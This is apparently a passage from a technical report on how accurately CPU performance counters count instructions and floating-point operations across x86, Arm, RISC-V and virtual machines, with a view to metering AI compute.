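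When the processor undoes instructions, the performance counters apparently do not return to their earlier values. If it retires an atomic instruction and the next 40 instructions, then has to undo and rerun all 41, the total includes both attempts and is 41 too high. Comments in the *counters.rs* file of measureme, a library that the Rust programming language project uses to profile its compiler, give this as the presumed cause of unpredictable overcounts on Zen. They also note that code that allocates memory contains atomic instructions, so a program can be affected even if its author never wrote one.

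SpecLockMap can disturb counts that interrupts do not affect. If the discarded work includes conditional branches, the processor counts those twice too, and rr depends on that count. According to rr's instructions for Zen owners, the debugger will not work reliably unless they disable SpecLockMap. This requires administrator access to set one bit in a control register.

The setting is lost when the machine restarts or sleeps. On some systems, Linux also undoes it by accident, because the same register contains a security setting that the kernel switches on and off as it moves between programs. Each switch restores the old value of the SpecLockMap bit, until eventually every core has SpecLockMap on again. Owners can avoid this by keeping the security setting constant for the whole system, which reduces security or speed somewhat, or by loading a small kernel module. A program can test whether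 SpecLockMap is active. The measureme library does this by running an atomic instruction and checking another counter that reliably stays at zero only when SpecLockMap is off.

Intel processors can have a similar problem with transactions, which let a program attempt a group of instructions as a unit and discard the results if another core interferes. O'Callahan and colleagues found that, in one form of this feature, the ordinary conditional-branch counter also counted branches from failed transactions. Intel provides a setting that counts only events from transactions that succeed.

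### Programs that really run different instructions

Some variation comes from the program itself, as with the address-based lookup tables that Weaver and McKee had to control for. The Rust compiler has the same problem on a larger scale because it and LLVM, which it uses to generate machine code, store many items in such tables. Its instruction count can therefore change from run to run even though it should produce the same output.

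Turning off address randomization removes only part of this variation. The comments in measureme describe how even the length of a process number can matter. If a program includes its process number in some text, process 10000 needs one more byte than process 9999, and the longer text may cause the memory allocator to place later data somewhere else. Every table arranged by address can then behave differently. Timers have a similar effect. The allocator in official releases of the Rust compiler releases unused memory after ten seconds, by which point the program will not have reached exactly the same instruction on each run.

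A tester can compare two events to tell these changes apart from counter errors. On Intel processors where the count of retired conditional branches is exact, interrupts raise the instruction total but not the branch total. A program that takes a different path will usually change both. If ten runs give identical branch counts but slightly different instruction counts, interrupts probably caused the difference.

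People profiling a program may want to suppress the real variation between runs because it makes two versions of the program harder to compare. A meter should include that variation, because the processor actually did the extra work. Anyone checking a meter by running the same job twice would need to allow for it, or they might mistake a correct reading for a counter error.

### Subtracting the interrupts

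If each interrupt adds exactly one instruction, software can count the interrupts and subtract them. Many processors have a separate event for this. The measureme library sets up one counter for user-mode instructions and another for hardware interrupts, reads both at the beginning and end of a measurement, and works out

corrected count = (instructions − interrupts at the end) − (instructions − interrupts at the start)

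In an invented example, a program executes exactly two billion instructions. While it runs, 253 hardware interrupts and 40 page faults occur. Each one adds an extra count, so the instruction counter rises by 2,000,000,293.

| Invented example | Start | End | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction counter | 700,000,000 | 2,700,000,293 | 2,000,000,293 |
| Interrupt counter | 5,100 | 5,353 | 253 |
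| Instructions minus interrupts | 699,994,900 | 2,699,994,940 | 2,000,000,040 |

The correction removes the error from all 253 interrupts but not from the 40 page faults, which the interrupt event doesn't count. On Zen processors, measureme has an experimental alternative that subtracts an undocumented event, 0420, which appears to count both interrupts and exceptions such as page faults. If so, the event would rise by 293 in the example, and subtracting it would give exactly two billion. The developers aren't sure exactly what the event counts, and suggest that it might be the iret instructions themselves.

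Timing can also introduce a small error, because the library has to read the two counters one after the other, starting with the instruction counter. If an interrupt arrives between the two readings at the end of a measurement, only the interrupt count includes it, and the corrected result is one too low. If this happens at the start, the result is one too high. These errors do not grow with the length of the measurement, so they matter mainly when a profiler measures thousands of very short pieces of code.

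### Where subtraction fails

The correction needs a reliable count of interrupts, which some processors don't provide. Weaver and colleagues say that the Atom and Pentium D have no usable event for counting them and that Nehalem's is unreliable when two threads share a core. Software can use Linux's own count instead, but that may include interrupts that occurred while another program was running, and it omits the firmware interrupts that the kernel doesn't detect.

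Even where the event exists, Intel may not document it. According to comments in measureme, Intel documents the interrupt event only from Skylake onward, but the same event code also worked on several older processors, back to Sandy Bridge. Weaver and colleagues' published table of events lists it for Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge, so the Rust developers believe that Intel once documented it and then removed it. On an Intel processor it does not recognize, measureme uses the Skylake code and prints a warning. If that code selected a different event on a new chip, subtracting its count could make the total less accurate.

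Subtracting the interrupt count also doesn't correct errors that have other causes. The count doesn't show how often a program ran fldcw or how much work SpecLockMap discarded. Correcting a repeatable overcount still requires an instrumentation tool, and Weaver and colleagues say such correction is generally impossible in real time.

On Skylake, correcting for interrupts might introduce another error. Subtracting them requires a second counter, and O'Callahan saw Skylake overcount only when he used more than one. For a program that copies a lot of memory with string instructions, the correction could therefore remove a few hundred interrupt counts from the total but add an unknown number of false counts.

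## How well have CPUs counted floating-point operations?

People usually express the computation behind an AI model in floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers that can have a fractional part. The CPU events that count these operations are therefore a closer parallel to an AI compute meter than the count of retired instructions, but their record is much worse. On one generation of Intel processors the count was often several times too high, and a later generation had hardly any events for counting floating-point operations.

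### From instructions to operations

Ahn, a computer scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes in *Measuring FLOPS Using Hardware Performance Counter Technologies on LC systems* that counting operations instead of instructions makes comparisons between machines fair. One processor may need eight instructions for arithmetic that another does in one. But most CPU events count instructions, so software has to convert those counts to operations.

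Intel (2015) works through the conversion in a guide to its Software Development Emulator, which counts a program's instructions without using the performance counters. The first step is to decide which instructions count as floating-point operations. Intel includes addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots, reciprocals, and taking the larger or smaller of two numbers, but concedes that "there is some debate" about the list. A division counts as one operation, like an addition, although it takes the processor much longer.

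The next step is to work out how many operations each instruction performs. A scalar instruction produces one result, while a vector instruction does the same arithmetic on several numbers. A double-precision number takes up 64 bits, so a 512-bit vector instruction can handle eight. A fused multiply-add (FMA) multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one instruction, which by convention counts as two operations. If a program executes a 512-bit double-precision FMA 500 times, it performs 8 × 2 × 500 = 8,000 operations.

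For a whole program in double precision, the total is

operations = scalar + 2 × (128-bit) + 4 × (256-bit) + 8 × (512-bit)

where each term is the number of instructions of that width, with every FMA counted twice. Intel's example is a molecular dynamics program. Counting each FMA once gave 173.3 billion operations, and counting them a second time added 26.6 billion. Skipping that step would have missed 13% of the total. In a matrix multiplication, which can consist almost entirely of FMAs, it would miss nearly half.

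Some processors can also mask a vector instruction so that it operates on only some of the vector's elements. In another of Intel's examples, a program executed a masked FMA 862,280 times, using fewer than six of the eight elements on average. Counting all eight would overstate that instruction's work by 37%.

Intel compared its method's totals for four programs with reference totals from NERSC, an American supercomputing center. Intel's totals were 2.5% to 10% higher. Intel did not investigate why, but suggests that the reference totals may come from theory instead of the compiled code, or that Intel and NERSC may have counted different instructions. Intel's method did not use performance counters, so two reasonable totals for the same program can differ by up to 10% even before any counter error.

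### One program, five counts

The test program by Weaver and colleagues includes floating-point and vector arithmetic, and they ran it while counting an event for SSE instructions on most of their machines. The table shows the average count from ten runs on five of those machines and the largest deviation from that average.

| Processor | Event | Average count | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
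| Intel Atom | Retired vector instructions (code C7) | 88,293,855 | 70,345 |
| Intel Core2 | Retired vector instructions (code CE) | 23,200,000 | 0 |
| Intel Sandy Bridge | Executed double-precision SSE operations (code 10) | 23,136,313 | 18,585 |
| Intel Ivy Bridge | Executed double-precision SSE operations (code 10) | 5,434,935 | 26,195 |
| AMD Phenom | Retired SSE operations (code 03) | 15,800,000 | 0 |

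The Atom's count is more than five times the Phenom's, but both could be correct because the events have different definitions. Weaver and colleagues explain that some floating-point events count retired instructions, while others count micro-ops or include speculative work. Some cover only arithmetic, and others cover any instruction involving floating-point numbers. Even the Atom and Core2 events, whose names are almost identical, have different event codes. They also found the correct values hard to work out from the program's code, so there is no known true count to compare these with.

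The Core2 and Phenom each gave the same count in all ten runs, probably because interrupts do not add to these counts as they do to the count of all instructions. But a regulator who applied one limit to the "SSE count" on every machine would treat the same program as over five times larger on an Atom than on a Phenom.

Different definitions can't so easily explain why the Sandy Bridge count is four times the Ivy Bridge count, because Weaver and colleagues used the same event code on both. They do not say what caused the difference, and Intel did not document the event for Ivy Bridge until September 2013.

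### Why Sandy Bridge counted too many

On Sandy Bridge, the floating-point counts were wrong even by the events' own definitions. John McCalpin, a performance specialist at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, explains why in the University of Texas at Austin's *Notes on the mystery of hardware cache performance counters* (2013). The counters increase when the processor issues an instruction, which means sending it to be executed. If a number the instruction needs hasn't arrived from memory, the processor rejects the instruction and issues it again later, perhaps many times. Each attempt adds to the count, although the processor does the arithmetic only once.

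A question on Intel's support forum, *Fluctuating FLOP count on Sandy Bridge*, illustrates the effect. The programmer's loop multiplied and added 20 million pairs of numbers, which should have taken 10 million vector instructions. When the program made 200,000 passes over the same 100 numbers in each array, the count was very close to 10 million. When it made five passes over arrays of four million numbers, the count rose to as much as 16.8 million. Both runs did the same arithmetic, but the larger arrays total about 96 megabytes, far too much for the fastest caches, so the processor had to wait for data.

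McCalpin reports a stricter test, which he came upon by accident, in *Preventing FP overcounts for AVX instructions on Sandy Bridge*. He was using STREAM, a benchmark that does simple arithmetic on large arrays, with AVX, Intel's 256-bit vector instructions. He modified a version of the program that loaded each group of four numbers in a single step so that it loaded them in two halves. The correct count for each version was 20 million.

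| Version | One thread | Eight threads |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83 million | 122 million |
| Data loaded in two halves | 20.06 million | 20.32 million |

The modified program did the same arithmetic and ran about 3.5% faster on one thread, but its count was less than a quarter of the original's. McCalpin thinks the extra loading step separates the arithmetic from the wait for memory, so the processor no longer retries the arithmetic. He tried to find a similar fix for the older SSE instructions but could only reduce their overcount from about 3.1 times the true value to 2.5.

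Re-issue explains the overcount much better than loads, stores and other non-arithmetic instructions do, because McCalpin's modified program had more of those instructions and its count fell. The guide to these events from PAPI, a software library that gives tools common names for counters on different processors, describes the AVX event as counting retired instructions and at one point attributes the excess to non-arithmetic instructions. It later gives re-issue as the explanation, after further experiments in which the overcount rose with the rate of cache misses. According to PAPI, Intel's engineers confirmed that the SSE events count speculatively, but the evidence for re-issue comes from outside testers.

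The error varied greatly from program to program. In PAPI's measurements, the count for optimized matrix multiplication, which uses each number many times once it is in the cache, was only 1% to 2% too high. Counts for STREAM, which uses each number once or twice, were 2.8 to 6.5 times the correct value. McCalpin describes overcounting by a factor of three to ten as common. In the University of Texas at Austin's *Counting stall cycles on the Intel Sandy Bridge processor* (2014), he mentions seeing floating-point retries exceed twelve times in a test he had not designed as a worst case.

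Training an AI model consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so a meter with this fault might be only slightly wrong during training. Generating text for one user at a time reuses data much less and is more like STREAM, so the same meter could greatly overcount the operations. A single correction factor for the chip would not help, because the error would depend on the workload.

McCalpin doubts that anyone could calculate the right factor for each program either. The number of retries depends on how long each piece of data takes to arrive, how well the hardware predicts which data the program will need, and the clock speed, which on his machines varied between 1.2 and 3.5 GHz. It also depends on how many cores compete for memory, as the results for one and eight threads show. No event counts the retries. An instrumentation tool could supply the true number of instructions, but then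 there would be little reason to use the counter.

On Sandy Bridge, PAPI's developers also had eight kinds of floating-point instruction to count but could rely on only three programmable counters, because two threads might share the core and the operating system might take a counter for a timer. One counter could be set to cover several kinds, but the result then looked more like a count of clock cycles. PAPI therefore offered separate totals for single and double precision, and redefined its general-purpose total, PAPI_FP_OPS, to include only scalar operations. A program that did all its arithmetic with vector instructions could perform trillions of operations and have almost none of them counted in PAPI_FP_OPS. Weaver, who wrote a PAPI test that performs exactly 1.5 million single-precision operations, warns in its opening comment of the "many many many things that can go wrong".

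### Haswell's missing events

Weaver and colleagues list no floating-point or SSE results for Haswell, the Intel design that followed Ivy Bridge. According to PAPI's guide, which cites McCalpin, the floating-point counters "have been disabled" on Haswell. The guide doesn't give Intel's reason. An obvious possible reason is the overcounting on the two previous designs, but that is a guess.

The hardware could still count some of this arithmetic. Röhl, Eitzinger and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of hardware events for successful performance pattern identification*, tested a server version of Haswell with LIKWID, their own measurement tools. Intel documented one event for all AVX instructions, including those that only move data. By trying undocumented masks for this event, Röhl and colleagues found they could count loads, stores and calculations separately.

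Röhl and colleagues checked the setting for calculations with short assembly programs that used only AVX instructions. The average error was below 0.07% in every test, and the largest error was 0.16%. These counts are much more accurate than Sandy Bridge's, but the event stayed at zero for programs without AVX instructions, and the researchers found no way to count scalar or SSE arithmetic.

The event also counted vinsertf128, an instruction that joins two halves of a vector and does no arithmetic. McCalpin had used this instruction to load data in two halves, which removed the overcount on Sandy Bridge but would have caused one on Haswell. Compilers often insert it, so the accuracy that Röhl and colleagues measured on hand-written code does not extend to every compiled AVX program.

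Röhl and colleagues then ran a larger program in which two threads multiplied a triangular matrix by a vector 1,000 times. One thread processed 25,167,872 elements and the other 8,390,656, a ratio of 3 to 1. The AVX counts had a ratio of 2.991 to 1, an error of 0.29%. They label these counts "floating point ops", but the first thread's count of 12.6 billion is about what one would expect for instructions. Each element needs a multiplication and an addition, so 1,000 passes take about 50 billion operations, or 12.6 billion instructions at four numbers each. This doesn't affect the ratio, but someone who took the label literally would understate the work by a factor of four.

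Röhl and colleagues also tested events that measure data movement, which could help check claims about computation. For seven simple programs that stream through arrays, the measured bandwidth was on average between 1% too low and 2% too high, and the worst error was an undercount of about 6%.

The events for data passing between cores were far less accurate. In one test, a thread wrote a known number of cache lines (the small blocks in which processors move memory) and a second thread on the same chip read them. When the true number was 200, the event counted 328 on average. Coordination between the threads probably added to that count. When the true number was 25,600, the event counted 8,995 on average. Intel admits that the event can miss up to 40% of transfers, but that would still leave at least 15,360 of the 25,600. Röhl and colleagues concluded that these events can suggest that data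 is moving between cores but can't measure how much.

### Counting at retirement

Intel's later processors count floating-point instructions when they retire, which should remove the overcount from retries. In the discussion *Counting FLOPs on Intel Skylake servers*, Gravelle (2020) asked how to count operations because his totals were too low. McCalpin replied that the new events had been correct in all his tests, at least by Intel's definition. He explained that a fused multiply-add (FMA) increases the counter by two, so software needs to multiply only by the number of elements in each vector.

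McCalpin suggested that the missing operations might never have run. If the same expression appears twice in a program, the compiler may calculate it once and reuse the answer, so an expected total based on the source code can be too high. He also noted that the events ignore masks, so they would overstate the work in a case like Intel's masked FMA, and that they treat division like addition. He had not tested them with extremely small numbers or with values outside the normal range.

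AMD's Zen 2 processors also have floating-point events, but before version 5.6 Linux could not combine the two counters these events need, according to a developer's note in AlmaLinux's *Rebase to papi-7.2.0*.

PAPI's developers now use the Counter Analysis Toolkit to find out more systematically what such events count. It runs many short programs, each with a known number of one type of instruction, and records how the count for every event on the processor changes. Danalis, Jagode and colleagues described an early version in *Counter Inspection Toolkit* (2019). Barry, Danalis and Dongarra (2024), in *Automated Data Analysis for Defining Performance Metrics from Raw Hardware Events*, added an automatic way to work out which events to combine and how to weight them.

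They explain it with an imaginary processor that has only two types of floating-point instruction, each with its own event. The toolkit runs three loops of scalar instructions and three loops of 256-bit fused multiply-add (FMA) instructions. Each FMA instruction performs eight operations.

| | Three scalar loops | Three FMA loops |
|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | 24, 48, 96 | 96, 192, 384 |
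| Scalar event | 24, 48, 96 | 0, 0, 0 |
| FMA event | 0, 0, 0 | 12, 24, 48 |

The scalar event plus eight times the FMA event gives the correct number of operations in all six loops. The full version covers 16 types of instruction and several hundred events, so the software first discards events that vary between runs or duplicate one another. It then chooses the weights by least squares, a standard method of finding the closest fit.

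On Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processors, the method selected eight events, four for each precision. For double precision, it found weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, matching the formula above, with an error of practically zero. Barry and colleagues could discard any floating-point event that varied by more than about one part in ten billion across repeated measurements and still have the ones they needed. For cache events, they had to allow variation of roughly 10%.

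The method can also show that a processor has no suitable event. When Barry and colleagues used it to look for a count of FMA instructions alone, the result was a weight of 0.8 for each event, with a large error. Each event increases by one for an ordinary instruction and by two for an FMA, but the total they wanted increases by zero for an ordinary instruction and by two for an FMA. No single weight can produce both, and 0.8 is the closest fit. They then confirmed from Intel's list that the processor has no separate event for FMAs.

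Barry's dissertation, *Automated Classification and Verification of Performance Counters* (2025), extended the approach to hardware that several cores share. For a single core, the results on Sapphire Rapids are good evidence that a modern CPU can count floating-point work almost exactly. But they come from short loops that test one type of instruction at a time. Any such loop that keeps its data close to the arithmetic units would not reveal a fault like Sandy Bridge's, which appeared when data was slow to arrive. The CPU tests also cover only single and double precision, whereas much of the arithmetic in AI now uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

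## Do Arm and other processors count more exactly than x86?

x86 is an unusually complicated instruction set. A single instruction can copy a whole block of memory, and even returning from an interrupt takes several micro-ops. If this complexity causes the counting errors, processors with simpler instructions might avoid them. Testers have studied other designs much less closely, but some of them do seem to count instructions exactly.

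### Smaller tests on other designs

Weaver and colleagues also tested two Arm processors, IBM's POWER6, Sun's Niagara T-1 (a SPARC processor) and Merced, Intel's first Itanium processor, whose IA-64 instruction set is very different from x86. They lacked the resources to write a test as detailed as their x86 one for each design, so they took a small assembly program from an earlier study of code size and repeated it 10,000 times.

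| Processor | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merced (IA-64) | Retired instructions, loads and stores | Apparently deterministic |
| POWER6 | Retired instructions | Deterministic |
| POWER6 | Branches | Too high |
| Niagara T-1 (SPARC) | Instructions | Deterministic |
| Arm Cortex-A8 and Cortex-A9 | Retired instructions | Nondeterministic |

A small program like this can reveal nondeterminism fairly well. Interrupts can arrive at any point, so if a processor counted an extra instruction for each one, almost any program that ran long enough would show it. But overcounting depends on particular instructions, and a small program leaves most of them out.

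Repeating a test program multiplies only the errors that the program already triggers. Intel's Nehalem, for example, counts some MMX instructions as conditional branches. If a program with ten conditional branches and no MMX instructions ran 10,000 times, the counter would read exactly 100,000 and the fault would not show. The results for Merced, POWER6 and Niagara are therefore reasonable evidence that interrupts do not disturb their instruction counts, but weak evidence that these processors count every type of instruction once. POWER6's branch count was too high even in this test, so the cause is probably something common.

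The counters on the Arm processors could not exclude the operating system's work, so each total included however many kernel instructions happened to run. This made every event nondeterministic. The hardware may have counted those instructions correctly, but the test couldn't show this because nobody knew the true total.

In the paper's results, several of the x86 machines had at least one event that gave the same value in every run, while the Arm Cortex-A8 and Cortex-A9 had none. The abstract nevertheless groups Arm with IA-64, POWER and SPARC as platforms whose events "have more determinism". All of these designs are more than fifteen years old, and Weaver and colleagues report no floating-point counts for any of them.

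### What Arm considers accurate enough

A beta version of Arm's CoreSight PMU specification (Arm, 2020) describes a standard design for performance monitors in processors and other parts of a chip. It calls the information from these monitors "approximately accurate" and allows "a reasonable degree of inaccuracy" to keep down the cost of building and checking the hardware. Each chip's designer decides how much inaccuracy to permit, so Arm, like Intel and AMD, gives no maximum error.

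Arm explains which kinds of error it considers reasonable. Under normal conditions, the performance monitor must give an accurate value. The value may be inaccurate in exceptional circumstances, such as when the processor moves between its secure and ordinary states, or in very unusual cases that do not repeat. Arm expects these unusual cases to come mostly from interrupts. Ordinary code must not be able to trigger an error systematically.

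For example, Arm would not consider it reasonable for a processor to leave a branch out of its count because of the way a loop is arranged, since a loop that ran a million times could then lose a million branches. Arm does accept losing one branch through a rare interaction with an interrupt. Designers must also document any situation in which they expect significant inaccuracy.

Arm's terms would be more useful to someone relying on a meter than Intel's description of its counts as "approximate", because they rule out errors that keep growing as ordinary code runs. Sandy Bridge's floating-point overcount would clearly violate them. It is harder to judge whether the extra instruction that x86 processors count at each interrupt would too, because interrupts arrive irregularly but the error occurs every time. The terms are less useful to a replay debugger such as rr, which can fail if the counter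 misses a single branch.

An exact counter can still give a wrong total if it has too few bits. Arm gives the example of an event that occurs once every ten clock cycles on a 2 GHz processor. A 32-bit counter returns to zero after 21.4 seconds, a 48-bit counter after just over 16 days and a 64-bit counter after almost 3,000 years. Software normally keeps a separate count of these overflows. Without that count, someone who read the 32-bit counter once an hour would miss more than 160 overflows and see only the events since the last one.

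### Faults in Arm counters

Arm processors have counter errata too. Intel, which has sold chips containing Arm cores, reports that the Cortex-A9 counts a barrier instruction called ISB as a branch, contrary to the Arm architecture (Intel, 2022). ISB makes the processor refetch the instructions after it, and the Cortex-A9 does this by treating ISB internally as a branch. Arm's instruction set is simpler than x86, but this error resembles one in the Core2, which counts cpuid as a branch.

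Intel's *PMU Counter Values May Be Inaccurate When Monitoring Certain Events* describes erratum 855827, which could be more serious. The retired-instruction event may count more instructions than the program executed. The trigger is an immediate branch, one whose destination is written into the instruction itself, and nearly every loop contains one. The erratum does not give the size of the excess, but a fault that ordinary loops can trigger is hard to reconcile with Arm's guidelines.

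The same erratum affects the filter that separates events in user programs from events in the operating system. An exception such as an interrupt should count toward the privilege level the processor was in when the exception occurred, but the faulty hardware counts it toward the level the processor enters. Weaver and colleagues suspect that a similar problem at the boundary between user programs and the operating system causes the extra count at each interrupt on x86.

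Two Arm cores on the same chip can also disagree. *PMU IRQ-exception counts on Cortex-A76 overcount by EL2 timer amount*, a post on Arm's developer forum, describes a programmer's count of the interrupts that a virtual machine received on a chip with both Cortex-A55 and Cortex-A76 cores. The A55's count matched the true number, while the A76's was consistently higher. The title links the excess to the timer of the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. This is one unconfirmed report, and the two cores may just treat the hypervisor's interrupts differently, but it is a reason to test each core design separately, even when they share an instruction set.

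### Why replay failed on Arm

The debugger rr needs a count that is identical in the recording and the replay. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability Extended Technical Report* that their approach could not work on Arm. This was because Arm programs updated memory shared between threads in a way that could make even a perfectly accurate count differ between the two runs.

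On x86, a program can make such an update with one atomic instruction. Arm programs used a short loop instead:

1. A load-exclusive instruction reads the value from memory and marks the address.
2. The program works out the new value, if it needs to.
3. A store-exclusive instruction writes the new value only if the mark is still there, and records whether it succeeded.
4. A conditional branch returns to the first step if the store failed.

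The documentation for DynamoRIO, an instrumentation tool, shows several of these loops in the standard C library. The shortest has three instructions: the load, the store and the branch. Another stores a value only if the old one was zero, so it also has a comparison and a second conditional branch in the middle.

The store can fail because another core has changed the value or because a hardware interrupt arrived between the load and the store. After an interrupt, the program has to repeat the loop even though nothing visible to it has changed. If a program uses the shortest loop a million times and interrupts cause five of the stores to fail, it executes 3,000,015 instructions instead of 3,000,000, and 1,000,005 conditional branches instead of 1,000,000. The number of failures can vary from run to run, and both counts vary with it.

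The counter is accurate here, but rr would get a different count at the same point in the program each time. Counting conditional branches instead of instructions, as rr does on Intel processors, would not help, because the retries change both counts.

O'Callahan and colleagues considered rewriting the loops, but compilers had inserted copies of them in so many places that rr would have had to either add code throughout each program as it ran or require changes to the compilers. One of rr's main aims was to avoid both.

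### What later Arm processors changed

Arm later added single instructions for these updates in an extension called LSE. One of them, compare-and-swap, replaces the value at a memory location only if it still matches an expected value. An interrupt does not make the instruction fail, but another thread can, by changing the value first. Because rr runs only one thread at a time and records when it switches between them, that failure happens again at the same point in the replay.

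rr's author, O'Callahan, reported experimental support for 64-bit Arm in *Instant replay* (roc, 2021), a comment on a news item about rr. The support covered only programs that used compare-and-swap instead of the load-exclusive and store-exclusive loop. Because rr needs a repeatable count, the port is indirect evidence that some newer Arm processors have at least one suitable event. It isn't evidence that the event matches the true number of branches, since replay can tolerate a steady overcount.

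The older loops still cause trouble, and a program may contain them even when it runs on a processor that has the newer instructions. A program built for both old and new Arm processors can check at startup which instructions are available. In GCC, a widely used set of compilers, the support library libgcc does this. According to a GCC bug report, some of a program's startup code may run before the check, so it could use the old loop on a new processor. Commenting on the report, roc (2022) acknowledged a limitation in rr. A few instructions executed at startup could therefore make the replay unreliable, even with a suitable processor and a program built for it.

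### RISC-V and the cost of exact counting

RISC-V is a newer instruction set that any company can use without paying for a license. Its instret counter counts retired instructions. O'Callahan (2018) asked whether this counter was exact in *RISC-V and deterministic record/replay tools (i.e. rr)*, a discussion on a RISC-V mailing list. rr requires the counter to increase by exactly *N* when a program retires *N* instructions, even if a page fault forces the processor to restart one of them.

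Jacob Bachmeyer replied that the precision was probably up to each chip's designer, "like so much else in RISC-V", though this was a guess rather than a reading of the specification. He favored requiring an exact count. He argued that an instruction the processor has to restart did not retire the first time, so counting it twice would contradict the counter's definition. He also proposed a way to count only instructions retired in user mode. Without one, a RISC-V processor would have the same problem as the Cortex-A8 and Cortex-A9.

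RISC-V also has Arm's older kind of update loop. The architecture guarantees that certain simple loops will eventually succeed, and Bachmeyer asked whether the processor could delay interrupts so that these loops succeeded on the first attempt. O'Callahan answered that a page fault could still interrupt them. Cesar Eduardo Barros suggested counting failed stores. Software could set the counter to one below its limit, so that the next failure would make it overflow and stop the program. O'Callahan agreed that this would meet rr's needs if the processor stopped at exactly the right instruction. The debugger could then detect when the extra instructions occurred, although the proposal would not prevent them.

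Allen Baum, another participant, saw no reason why counting retired instructions exactly should be difficult on any processor. The results from POWER6 and Niagara give his view some support, although the tests were small. The thorough x86 test provides better evidence that narrower events can be counted exactly, since Core2 did so for stores and Westmere for conditional branches. Albert Cahalan, who was building a replay system for whole machines, blamed Intel's difficulties with instruction counts on the complexity of x86. That may be part of the explanation, but the Arm errata show that a simpler instruction set does not guarantee a correct count.

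The main obstacle may be that chip makers have little reason to spend more on accuracy. Arm explicitly accepts some error to save money on design and testing, and Weaver's web page *Hardware Performance Counter Issues* describes correct counts as a low priority for chip designers. Weaver and colleagues suggest that processors could offer fewer or simpler events in exchange for exact counts, since few people use the full set.

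## What happens to counts inside a virtual machine?

A program on a rented cloud server usually runs inside a virtual machine, which may share a physical computer with other customers' machines. The hypervisor controls the real performance counters. Each virtual machine, or guest, can read at most a virtual PMU, a set of counters that the hypervisor presents to it. Even if the hardware counts perfectly, a guest could get a wrong total if the hypervisor shares the counters incorrectly.

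### Sharing one set of counters

A hypervisor runs each virtual processor on a physical core for a while, then gives the core to another. *Virtualizing Performance Counters*, by Serebrin and Hecht, describes how the hypervisor maker VMware proposed to handle counters during these switches. Under this proposal, the hypervisor saves the counter values along with the other registers when it takes a virtual processor off a core, and restores them when that virtual processor runs again. Its counters therefore do not advance while other virtual processors use the core.

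The guest's operating system does something similar when it switches between its own programs. Nikolaev and Back (2011), in *Perfctr-Xen*, point out that neither layer knows when the other one switches. Their system for Xen, a widely used hypervisor, makes the two layers cooperate. It also tries to avoid rewriting the counters at every switch, which took 66 to 93 clock cycles per register. The library it builds on leaves the hardware counter running and calculates

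thread's count = count at its last pause + (counter now − counter when it last resumed)

Suppose a thread had counted 5,000 events when it last paused, resumed when the counter read 80,000, and now reads 83,000. Its count is 8,000, the earlier 5,000 plus the 3,000 since it resumed. But if the hypervisor ran another guest after the thread resumed and the software didn't allow for it, some of those 3,000 events came from the other guest.

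The hypervisor also has to control what the guest counts. When the guest writes to a control register to select an event, the processor stops the guest and switches to the hypervisor. This is called trapping, and each such switch is called an exit. In the VMware design, the hypervisor passes the guest's request to the real counter mostly unchanged. If the counter overflows, the hypervisor receives the interrupt and forwards it to the guest.

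### Whose work belongs in the total?

Some ordinary instructions also cause an exit. When a program uses CPUID to look up the processor's features, for example, the hypervisor works out what the guest should see, returns it and resumes the guest at the next instruction. If the counters pause during this work, the guest's total omits the CPUID instruction. If they keep running, the total includes the instructions the hypervisor ran to produce the answer.

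Serebrin and Hecht propose treating events differently according to whether the program alone determines the correct count. It does for retired instructions and branches, so the hypervisor adds what the guest's code should have added, which is exactly one instruction for a CPUID. Calculating how many cache misses or clock cycles the real instruction would have caused would require simulating the whole processor, so the design lets those counters run while the hypervisor works for the guest. A CPUID can then appear to cause cache misses, which never happens on a physical machine. Serebrin and Hecht accept this because it shows programmers that the instruction is slow in a virtual machine. They also acknowledge that it can distort ratios such as cache misses per instruction, since only the cache-miss count includes the hypervisor's work.

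VMware's products use this hybrid method by default, and Broadcom's *Using Virtual CPU Performance Monitoring Counters* lists two alternatives. In the invented example below, a program runs a million instructions directly on the hardware. It also runs a thousand CPUID instructions, and the hypervisor runs 2,000 instructions to handle each one.

| Setting | Instructions included | Total |
|---|---|---|
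| guest | Only guest instructions that run directly on the hardware | 1,000,000 |
| hybrid | All guest instructions, including those the hypervisor handles | 1,001,000 |
| vcpu | Everything the processor runs for the guest, including hypervisor code | 3,000,000 |

Real differences should usually be much smaller, because guests on a well-tuned system seldom cause exits. Each of the three totals is correct by its own definition, and one line in the virtual machine's configuration file determines which one the guest sees. A metering agreement would have to specify that setting. Customers who share an accelerator would need a similar rule for work done on their behalf.

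The hybrid setting excludes hypervisor work from the counts of only two types of event, retired instructions and retired branches. Counts of all other events, which would include floating-point operations, can mix guest and hypervisor code. This probably has little effect on a floating-point total, since hypervisor code should rarely need floating-point arithmetic.

Sometimes the guest can't use a hardware counter because the host, the physical machine's own software, is already using it. VMware marks most such counters as unavailable, which the guest can detect when it starts. VMware emulates the cycle counters instead, but the emulated core-cycle counter may count cycles of a fixed reference clock even though the core's speed varies.

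### An extra branch in Xen

Before relying on a counter, rr runs a loop with exactly 500 conditional branches. In some Xen guests, the counter reported 501. *VPMU interrupt unreliability* (Huey, 2017) traced the extra branch to a workaround that Xen's developers added in 2010.

The workaround concerned counters set to interrupt the processor when they overflow to zero. On older Intel chips, the counter had usually reached a small number such as 3 or 5 by the time the interrupt arrived. On Nehalem, it could still be exactly zero, and if software then allowed further interrupts without changing the counter, the processor immediately sent another one.

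An ordinary operating system avoids this because it normally reloads the counter before allowing interrupts again. Xen leaves the reloading to the guest but has to allow interrupts before the guest can respond, so it risked an endless series of interrupts. Its developers prevented this by changing the counter's value from zero to one, which added to the count a branch that the program never executed.

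Whether this happens depends on how quickly the interrupt arrives, so the error varies from run to run. Huey found that the number of extra branches exactly matched the number of times Xen used the workaround, and that the errors disappeared when he removed it. Together, these results are unusually strong evidence that the workaround caused the errors.

Fixing it was harder because nobody knew which processors needed the workaround. In 2013, Xen's developers extended the workaround from Nehalem to a much larger family of Intel processors. By 2017, they still couldn't agree which published erratum it was meant to address, and Intel's engineers had been unable to help. One developer was tempted to remove it, but the discussion ended that October without an agreed fix.

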